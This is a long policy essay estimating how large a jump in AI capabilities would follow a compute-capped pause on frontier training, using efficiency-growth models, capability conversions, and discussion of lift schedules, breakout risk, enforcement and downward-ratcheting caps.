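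As a rough guide, the gain from a method with the Transformer's k of 0.39 would grow about 11-fold between 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, and 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. Such a method, if it saved 3× at the limit, would save over 30× in the larger run. If regulators or the laboratory measured the overhang with tests at the legal scale, they would miss most of that gain.

The mistake corrected in 2022 is a real example of small experiments misleading developers. The 2020 advice was to spend most new compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text. Later researchers traced the error partly to choices that matter most in small models, and Lourie and colleagues say that early language models were trained too little as a result. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted because it did little harm until training runs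 became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

Careful small experiments could reveal some of these gains in advance. Lourie and colleagues tested this on the question of where to place the normalisation layers, which took the field nearly three years to settle. They trained hundreds of models with between 4 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and found that the modern arrangement scaled better.

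They already knew the answer, though, and their forecast for larger models depended on whether they assumed that both arrangements would eventually reach the same minimum loss. The modern arrangement stayed ahead under that assumption, but when they let the minimum differ, the old one appeared to do better at sizes larger than those they had tested. Their method also doesn't work for research on data, because it requires the data to stay the same.

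How well small experiments can show whether a gain will hold in a large run depends on how far laboratories have to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues made good predictions for models eight times larger than those they had used to fit their scaling law, or about 60 times the compute. Extrapolating from MIRI's limit to Grok 4's training run would cover a 500-fold increase in compute, which is a bigger leap but not a hopeless one. A researcher with only 16 H100s, who can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, would have to extrapolate 50,000-fold to reach the size of Grok 4's run.

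The hidden gains would probably not all arrive with the first large run after the pause ends, because the laboratory wouldn't know which of its old ideas to use. But Forethought argues that more compute makes such ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a clumsy version at today's scale might beat an LSTM by 100× instead of 1,000×, and researchers would be unlikely to miss that. For the same reason, Forethought doubts that governments could hold back algorithmic progress while letting training runs keep growing.

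A cap like MIRI's would not necessarily have prevented either of the two big scale-dependent discoveries, because the original experiments behind each used less than 10^24 FLOP in total. Such discoveries are rare, with only two in the 11 years up to 2023. If they kept arriving at random at the same average rate, there would be roughly a 30% chance of at least one more during a two-year pause. AI systems that can run thousands of small experiments might raise that chance, while losing large-scale tests would lower it.

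## How large the jump would be

The simplest way to estimate the jump is to compound a yearly rate of efficiency progress over the length of the pause. At 3× a year, the starting point suggested above for frontier progress, a five-year pause would lead to a 243× jump (3^5). At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the jump would be 100,000×. *The Closing Window* cites published rates of up to 60× a year, which would make it nearly 800 million×.

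Such figures assume that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate under a cap. But laboratories achieved that rate while their computing power was growing several-fold a year. If the extra computing power helped them find better methods, research would slow down without it, and the jump would be smaller.

The estimates below allow for this. They are original calculations that apply published equations to a case their sources do not cover. They show what follows from certain assumptions and are not forecasts.

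### An equation for efficiency research

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how AI progress would change if computing power grew more slowly. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

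Their model has two parts. The first makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. The second describes how research raises efficiency, using a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency multiplier, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, E is experimental compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ determines how much research speeds up when experimental compute increases. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by about 40%.

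The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed amount of experimental compute would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as efficiency rises.

When experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency in this model soon grows steadily too, at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied this model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend.

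Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in training compute. The theory predicts that the time horizon will rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, or 95% after adjusting for differences in how developers balanced model size and the amount of training text. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive, because they had only two families and the lines seemed to flatten at the highest levels of compute.

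The test also covers only the first part of the model. Because methods within a family stay the same, the data cannot show whether experimental compute drives the discovery of better methods, which is the question that matters most for an algorithmic overhang. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, and that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, never slows progress. They argue that this is plausible, and it also simplifies the mathematics.

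### Five years with experimental compute frozen

Suppose that a pause holds experimental compute at its starting level. E^λ is then a constant. If efficiency was growing at a rate g when the pause began, the equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

With A equal to 1 at the start, the efficiency multiplier after T years is

A(T) = (1 + βgT)^(1/β)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the old yearly rate, so it is 1.10 for 3× a year and 2.30 for 10×. At an old rate of 3×, five years give a factor of 1 + 1.10 × 5, or about 6.5×, if β is 1, and (1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 5)^2, or about 14×, if β is 0.5.

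| Length of pause | Old rate 3×: compounded | Old rate 3×: frozen, β = 1 | Old rate 3×: frozen, β = 0.5 | Old rate 10×: compounded | Old rate 10×: frozen, β = 1 | Old rate 10×: frozen, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3× | 2.1× | 2.4× | 10× | 3.3× | 4.6× |
| 2 years | 9× | 3.2× | 4.4× | 100× | 5.6× | 11× |
| 5 years | 243× | 6.5× | 14× | 100,000× | 12.5× | 46× |
| 10 years | 59,000× | 12× | 42× | 10 billion× | 24× | 157× |

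The frozen figures are so much lower because, in this model, efficiency grows exponentially only while experimental compute does. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and before the freeze laboratories made up for this by running more experiments. A freeze stops the growth in experiments, so progress slows. With a pre-freeze rate of 3× and β at 1, efficiency doubles in the first year but rises by only about 20% in the fifth.

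The freeze also makes the disputed yearly rate less important. After five years, the compounded figures for 3× and 10× differ by a factor of about 400, compared with two or three for the frozen figures.

The choice of β then matters more, and nobody has measured it well. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, but the size of the overhang under a freeze depends on β alone. At that ratio, β is about 1.05 if λ is 1 and about 0.53 if λ is 0.5, so the two values in the table cover a reasonable range.

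Past growth in compute narrows the choice a little. Tadepalli uses 3.7× a year for growth in spending on compute. If efficiency grew steadily at 3× a year alongside it, λ must be 0.84 if β is 1, or 0.42 if β is 0.5. Both are believable. If efficiency grew at 10× a year and β is 1, λ would have to be 1.76, so doubling the compute for experiments would more than triple the speed of research. That is hard to believe, since some of the extra experiments would surely duplicate others. Someone who accepts the 10× rate should therefore prefer 46× to 12.5×.

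### If research inputs keep growing

The model can also allow for a pause in which laboratories go on buying chips. Let f be the growth rate of research inputs during the pause, as a fraction of their old growth rate. If efficiency and inputs were growing in step beforehand, the multiplier after T years is

A(T) = [1 + (e^(fβgT) − 1) / f]^(1/β)

When f is 1, research inputs grow as before and the formula gives the compounded figure of 243×. As f approaches 0, it gives the frozen figures.

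According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5× a year. If investment stopped growing and laboratories gained only from better chips, experimental compute would grow roughly 1.5× a year instead of 3.7×, so f would be about 0.31. With an old rate of 3×, the five-year gain in efficiency rises from 6.5× to 15× if β is 1, and from 14× to 28× if β is 0.5.

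The better chips would also be available for the first large training run after the pause. Hardware that improves 1.5× a year would be 7.6× better after five years. Multiplying this by the efficiency gain gives a total rise in effective compute of about 120× to 220×. More than half of the doublings in that total would come from better chips or from the additional research they made possible.

Chips freed from large training runs would give research a one-time boost at the start. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a laboratory's research compute, based on Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Moving that tenth to experiments would raise the five-year gain from 6.5× to just 7×. If training had taken half, the gain would be 11× with β at 1, or 22× with β at 0.5.

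Growth in staff could matter more. An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the equation and notes that OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because compute still grows. If compute stops growing altogether, the weight given to labour makes a large difference, and the sources disagree about what that weight should be. Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, while Tadepalli cites the same 2025 essay as giving two-thirds to compute.

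If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while experimental compute stayed frozen, efficiency would rise between 10× and 23× in five years with β at 1, and between 19× and 38× with β at 0.5. The higher figure in each range comes from giving labour more weight. But a pause that froze compute would probably also discourage hiring. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that growth in staff and compute would slow together, because both depend on the same investment.

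### From multiples to years of progress

A factor of 6.5 in effective compute does not make a model 6.5 times as capable. An estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* helps convert such factors into capability. The paper used three families of Llama models to estimate how much models improve when developers increase training compute and change nothing else. A tenfold increase adds about 0.39 units on the paper's capability scale.

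The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the first scale and 130 on the index, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds about 9 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a tenfold increase equals about eight months of progress at that rate.

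The table applies this to a five-year pause. In each range, the lower figure is for β = 1 and the higher for β = 0.5, except in the staff-growth row, where the range also covers both weights for labour.

| What happens during the five years | Rise in effective compute | Index points | Months of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute frozen, old rate 3× | 6.5×–14× | 7–11 | 6–9 |
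| The same, with research compute doubled at the start by chips from large runs | 11×–22× | 10–12 | 8–11 |
| The same as the first row, with staff growing 1.6× a year | 10×–38× | 9–15 | 8–12 |
| Experimental compute frozen, old rate 10× | 12.5×–46× | 10–15 | 9–13 |
| Flat investment, chips improving 1.5× a year, old rate 3× | 120×–220× | 19–21 | 16–18 |
| Efficiency compounds at 3×, no hardware gain | 243× | 22 | 19 |
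| Efficiency compounds at 3×, compute grows 3.7× a year | 170,000× | 48 | 41 |

The jump in the first row is about as large as the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later. People would notice a jump of that size if it came all at once. But without a pause, five years at the recent pace would have added 70 points, so laboratories would recover only 11–15% of the lost progress immediately. Of the two simplified models AI Impacts describes, this result is much closer to the one in which progress resumes from where it stopped.

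The conversion is rough. The last row assumes that nothing slowed down, so it should come to 60 months (five years) of progress, but it comes to 41. Either efficiency has been growing faster than 3× a year, or extra compute improves current models more than it improved the Llama models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year for efficiency. At 6×, the last row would come to 53 months. The three Llama families also varied, gaining from about 7 to 11 index points for each tenfold increase in compute.

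Other conversions give somewhat larger jumps. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would make the jump in the first row worth 10 to 14 months of progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same jump lets AI systems complete tasks 2.3 to 3.3 times as long, which is worth 9 to 12 months with the time horizon doubling every seven months. A range of 6 to 14 months therefore seems fair for frozen experimental compute and an old rate of 3×.

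This range covers only the uncertainty in the conversion and in β, on the assumption that gains found in small runs hold in large ones. A single method whose advantage grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's could add about eight months to the jump. If many of the methods failed in large runs, the jump would be smaller than the table shows.

### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates could be far too low if AI systems do most of the research, because efficiency gains would then speed up further research. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this feedback loop and say their model holds only until it begins.

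A small change to the equation shows what the loop could do. Suppose that AI supplies all the labour, that the amount of labour rises in proportion to A, and that labour has a weight of α in research. The equation under a freeze becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β+αλ)

The growing AI workforce now offsets some or all of the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With an old rate of 3× a year, λ at 1, and labour and experimental compute equally important (α = 0.5), the five-year gain is 14× instead of 6.5× if β is 1. If β is 0.5, the two effects cancel exactly, so efficiency keeps growing 3× a year and the five-year gain is again 243×.

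If labour were all that mattered and β were 0.5, the equation would give infinite efficiency after 22 months. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow progress before then. One possible limit is the difficulty of dividing up the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that this could hold back progress even with millions of AI researchers.

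In a milder case, AI makes research faster when the pause begins but does not speed it up any further. If research started at twice its old speed, efficiency would initially grow at 9× a year instead of 3×. Compounding that rate for five years would give 59,000×, but with experimental compute frozen, the easy ideas run out sooner, and the gain is only 12× if β is 1, or 42× if β is 0.5.

### Published forecasts

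No published forecast directly estimates the size of the jump after a compute pause. The closest ones estimate how fast AI would progress after an agreement collapses, and they mostly assume that AI already does much of the research.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model to an agreement between two rival countries that freezes capability while computing power keeps growing. He assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it broke the agreement after two years.

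Gan's equations imply that if a five-year pause came at the start of his scenario, computing power would grow about 1,000-fold and research would restart 32 times as fast. The time needed to reach AI that surpasses top experts would shrink from 18 months to about one month. His model does not include stored algorithms.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates an even larger jump. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese agreement that would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. Forethought estimates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore run 25 times as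 fast if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a 2033 collapse and less than a day after a 2040 one.

Forethought adds that Plan A would also create a software overhang. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost immediately. Forethought does not estimate how much this would add. Its earlier *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* suggests that software improvements alone could bring more than three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates, but describes the analysis as necessarily speculative.

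These forecasts are much larger than the estimates above mainly because they start from different conditions. In the conversion used here, a hundredfold increase in effective compute equals about 16 months of progress. Forethought's 25-fold acceleration comes from using a hundredfold increase in compute to run and support AI researchers, whose discoveries then speed up further research.

The low figures for a frozen pause depend on a shortage of compute for experiments, which would ease if chips kept accumulating. Forethought points out that the extra compute could make an intelligence explosion possible where a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented one.

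## How stored gains become capabilities after a lift or a breakout

A stored efficiency gain raises frontier capabilities only after a laboratory trains a large model with the better method, which takes months. The conversions above express the gain as months of progress but ignore this delay. How abruptly capabilities jump depends on how fast laboratories can restart, and on whether the limit ends in one day, rises in steps or collapses because somebody broke it.

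### From the first legal day to a new model

If a cap on large training runs simply expired and laboratories had kept their chips, hardware would barely delay the first run. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. Supply has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A large company could free up that many by temporarily serving fewer customers.

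A run much larger than any before the pause might need a new site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the build time for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building an advanced chip factory takes four or five years.

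Companies could do much of this work before the cap ended. For example, they can apply for permits before they have the money. In its construction data, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time to fit out the interior and install the chips. A company with a finished shell could therefore open a site about five months after a lift. If it had already filled the building with chips to serve customers, it could start training there immediately.

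However, laboratories could not do their largest tests in advance. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long process. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they could do this work only up to that size. After the lift, a careful laboratory might try its new methods at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP before attempting 5×10^26. On 100,000 H100s, the first test would take about three days and the second about 29. The researchers would also need time to study the results and fix what had failed, so one or two months seems a reasonable minimum. A laboratory in a hurry could skip the tests, but it might waste the main run.

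The main training run has to wait for the lift. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, someone at Epoch AI wrote that large runs often took up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. That figure is probably out of date. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the longest runs would take roughly seven months in December 2026. Epoch AI expects the growth to end at about nine months, probably around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. After a lift, competition could instead push laboratories to use more chips and finish sooner.

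Epoch AI notes that developers often wait weeks or months after training a model before announcing it publicly. They can use this time for safety tests, but they can also use the model internally, including for AI research. *The Closing Window* adds that nobody can currently prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. If a model is dangerous even before its release, the useful delay lasts only until training ends.

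| Stage | Approximate time | Can a laboratory do it before the lift? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | None if it kept them; six months to buy tens of thousands | Yes, unless the pause limits chips |
| Building a large site | One to two years; 122 days at the fastest | Yes, unless the pause limits construction |
| Testing methods at scale | At least one or two months | Only up to the capped size |
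| Main training run | Three to seven months | No |
| Safety tests and release | Weeks to months | It can only prepare the tests |

A well-prepared laboratory might finish its first large model about five months after the pause is lifted, with two months of tests and three of training. If experimental compute had stayed frozen for five years and efficiency had been growing 3× a year beforehand, the stored gain would add 7 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace, the best score rises by about 6 points in five months, so the restart would look like progress at 1.2 to 1.9 times that pace. If efficiency had instead kept growing 3× a year throughout the pause, reaching 243×, the gain would be 22 points, and progress would run at nearly four times the recent pace.

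### How an agreement might end

Most proposals for limiting AI assume that the limits will eventually end, but few explain how. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute, like MIRI's proposal. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit once they are met, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently.

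He looked for precedents in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should lapse. They mainly set rules for how a country may leave early.

Finke therefore graded seven kinds of condition himself, using four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risks have fallen, even when companies try to meet it by any means available. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it holds. It preserves sovereignty if countries keep a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully. He gave accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

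| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
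| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members will specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is the simplest to write and probably the worst for an overhang. Finke points out that developers who are confident that members will not renew the agreement can spend the last part of it preparing to expand. They could have sites built, chips installed and methods chosen by the final day, leaving little besides large-scale testing and training to slow them down. Finke adds that members might have to tighten the limits to offset this, and that tighter limits are harder to enforce. Because the end date is known, interested parties would also know when to lobby.

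Progress in preparedness is the only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy. Members might ask a council of experts whether the danger has fallen enough, require a capable model that resists determined attempts to make it produce harmful output, or require a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Developers would find it harder to prepare for such a lift because nobody would know the date. Finke does not endorse any particular test, and he thinks a survey of experts today would show no clear majority for any test.

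He recommends a five-year agreement that combines several of these ideas. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

This plan keeps some of the weakness that Finke finds in a fixed time limit. Developers would know five years ahead when the cap might end, and a member that wanted it to end could refuse every proposed condition. If the members then chose to end the cap, laboratories could immediately use all the efficiency gains from those five years.

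Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The members need to be free to respond before it catches up. He chose four months because the fastest frontier site so far took around that long to build, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

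Better algorithms weaken this reasoning, because the outsider would need a smaller site and could build it faster. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall if the smallest restricted data centre becomes easier to build. His notice period also gives the departing country four months to prepare. If it could then train a model in three months, the other countries would have seven months between the announcement and the finished model.

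Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Their clause is meant to prevent a former member from becoming dangerous, whereas Finke's lets members keep up with an outsider. A country that complied with MIRI's clause would have few chips on which to use its stored methods.

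### Raising the limit in steps

Finke envisions a series of gradual increases but does not say how large they should be. Governments can use the efficiency multiplier to set them. Dividing the training compute of the best pre-pause model by the multiplier gives the amount that should now produce a model of about the same capability. Governments can make that amount the first limit and raise it as new models pass safety tests.

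The table illustrates this for an old frontier of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run. Governments triple the limit at each step, except for a smaller last step in the first two rows. Each step takes six months, three for training and three for tests and a decision.

| Multiplier when the pause ends | First limit (FLOP) | Steps back to 5×10^26 FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5× | 7.7×10^25 | 2 | 1 year |
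| 14× | 3.6×10^25 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| 243× | 2.1×10^24 | 5 | 2.5 years |

Tripling effective compute adds about 4 index points by the conversion used above, so capability would rise by roughly 9 points a year, compared with 14 before the pause. The steps spread the stored gains over several models, without removing them, and let people stop after each one. If a model failed its tests, the limit would stay where it was. The steps also restore the weaker, intermediate systems that Belrose wants developers to learn from.

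Efficiency would keep improving during the lift, so the schedule has to allow for that. If efficiency grew 3× a year, it would rise about 1.7-fold in each six-month step. For effective compute to triple in each step, governments could then raise the physical limit by only 1.7-fold. Returning to the old scale would take about twice as many steps as it would if they tripled the physical limit each time.

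Such a lift needs an estimate of the multiplier that all parties trust. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body tests models trained within the limits, partly to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than earlier ones needed. They propose a broad set of capability tests and a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. Both groups wanted to keep a cap up to date, but the same measurements could guide a lift.

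The first training run would test the estimated multiplier. If the multiplier is 6.5, a model trained at the first limit should roughly match the best one from before the pause. If it is 14, the model would have about twice the intended effective compute, which is worth 3 index points, or less than three months of recent progress. Governments could then correct the next limit before the error grew.

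Scale-dependent methods could cause a bigger mistake. If the technical body had measured the multiplier only at 10^24 FLOP, a method whose advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's would be more than five times as valuable at 7.7×10^25. Governments worried about this could start from the old cap of 10^24 and triple it repeatedly, taking four extra steps to reach 7.7×10^25. These steps could probably be quick, since most of the models would be weaker than those already in use.

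Companies would have a financial interest in a low estimate, because a lower multiplier means a higher first limit. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any relaxation condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that others may try to keep a limit after it is no longer necessary. The technical body would therefore need its own access to models and training methods.

The parties must also be willing to wait even though their chips could already support larger training runs. Going straight from the first limit to the old scale would bring the whole 6.5× gain in one run, equal to about six months of recent progress. Finke cites an estimate that American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. By skipping the steps, China could nearly close that gap, or the United States could nearly double it. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a gradual lift under such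 pressure, and this comparison supports her doubt. A stepped lift looks workable if each side can see that the other is keeping to the schedule, but fragile otherwise.

### Breakout

A stepped lift offers no protection against a party that resumes forbidden training, because that party will not follow the schedule. The risk then depends on how many chips the party needs and how long the others have to react.

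A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, each chip performs about 4×10^14 operations per second, or 3.4×10^21 over 100 days. The table shows what the same capability would require after a five-year pause, using the lowest estimate with frozen experimental compute and the figure for uninterrupted growth of 3× a year. The last column is for a party that still uses 29,000 chips.

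| Efficiency multiplier | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Time on 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (start of the pause) | 10^26 | 29,000 | 100 days |
| 6.5× | 1.5×10^25 | 4,500 | 15 days |
| 243× | 4.1×10^23 | 120 | 10 hours |

With the faster arithmetic that MIRI assumes, the chip counts would be about 12,000, 1,800 and 50. They could also be lower because matching an old capability is catch-up progress. If catch-up progress had been running at Scher's rate of 20× a year before experimental compute froze, the five-year multiplier would be about 16× (with β at 1), and 1,800 H100s would be enough even with the slower arithmetic.

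In the 243× case, the run would fall within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A developer would still need approval for it, but a fixed cap would no longer block the capability it was meant to prevent.

Efficiency gains shorten the warning time partly by reducing the hardware a party needs, which leaves less for others to notice. A site the size of Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The largest site in Epoch AI's records had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, so the 29,000 chips needed before these gains were already modest by comparison. A gain of 6.5× would bring the necessary cluster below the 10,000 chips that MIRI's researchers expect intelligence services to find. A gain of 243× would bring it close to 100 chips, and Scher and colleagues think finding clusters smaller than that may become quite difficult.

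Training also finishes sooner on any given cluster. If a government openly takes over a declared site, inspectors will know immediately, but they may have 15 days to respond instead of 100. The shorter window matters because stopping a model after training is much harder than stopping the training. According to *The Closing Window*, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte.

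The temptation to defect grows for the same reasons. A breakout takes fewer resources, other governments have less chance of stopping it, and the same chips produce a more capable model. Each side also knows that its rival faces the same temptation, and may break the agreement for fear that the rival will do so first.

Whether defection is worthwhile also depends on who holds the stored methods. For deterrence, an overhang that everybody shares is less dangerous than one that a single party controls. If researchers publish their methods during the pause, every country with chips can use them, so a defector gains only a head start of perhaps a few months before the others notice and resume training. In exchange, it gives up the agreement and enters a race that all sides would run faster than before. If one country has kept much better methods secret, its advantage could last longer, and its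 rivals could not easily judge how large it was.

### Enforcement while the chips still exist

Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place makes a quick breakout possible, but they argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would probably be enough to stop a state that tried. Their draft agreement gathers large clusters into declared sites partly because other governments can more easily watch concentrated chips and disable them if necessary. A state that expects to lose its chips before it finishes training has little reason to start.

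Under the draft, members would normally respond first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy the hardware in a limited military strike. Scher and colleagues also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or governments could place key sites in third countries.

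*The Closing Window* similarly holds that any international restraint would probably require credible deterrence. It argues that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI development would probably be worried enough to act against somebody else's. That is plausible at the start of a pause. Five years later, different leaders may be in office, and they would have to consider military action against a nuclear power over a training run whose result nobody can predict.

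The draft's procedures also take time. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to provide clarification. If the agreement's council calls for an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These steps could be completed during a 100-day training run, or even a 15-day one, but a ten-hour run would end before the first deadline. States may skip the milder responses in an emergency. However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone whether to act.

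MIRI is confident that an agreement could be enforced if it restricted efficiency research as well as compute. That confidence supports a pause that caps only compute much less, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters as algorithms improved.

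## Whether lowering the cap over time would prevent the jump

A fixed cap on training compute limits AI capabilities less as algorithms and data improve. Governments could offset algorithmic progress with a downward-ratcheting cap, which they would lower over time. This could keep newly trained models at roughly the same capability throughout the pause. It would do much less to prevent the jump in capabilities when the pause ends, because researchers would still know the methods that made the lower cap necessary.

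### Who would lower the cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made an early and well-known version of the proposal in a March 2023 *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, lowered over the following years as training became more efficient. He also called for shutting down all large chip clusters and all large training runs.

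Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposes banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. Miotti notes that dangerous AI will need less computing power over time, partly because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting techniques. A future international agency would take over adjusting both limits.

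In *Taking control*, a companion paper, Miotti (2023) gives this job to a single international laboratory, the only body that could train models above the cap. A cap that is too loose could let somebody build human-level AI outside the laboratory, while one that is too strict would delay safe development. The laboratory's exemption matters for the overhang because its staff could try new methods at full scale during the pause, leaving fewer of them untested when it ended. However, one institution would then have far more capable AI than anyone else.

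Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the agreement's technical body can propose a new cap, and its director-general can impose one immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, but the cap can change between conferences. Scher and colleagues note that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. It also makes the limits hard to tighten, because the United States or China could veto a lower cap if it thought the change would hurt its own companies more.

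Article XIII lets the technical body test models that developers have trained within the limits, and those tests would provide the evidence for changing the cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two ways to turn such results into a rate of progress. Analysts can look for new models that match an older one with less compute, or hold compute fixed and measure how much capability has risen.

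Either method would miss part of the progress under the MIRI draft. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and smaller runs need no approval. The technical body would therefore learn little about unapproved methods that researchers had tried only in small models.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to act quickly on the advice of their expert panel. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

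### The rule and a worked schedule

These proposals contain no formula, but their aim implies one:

new cap = old cap / efficiency multiplier

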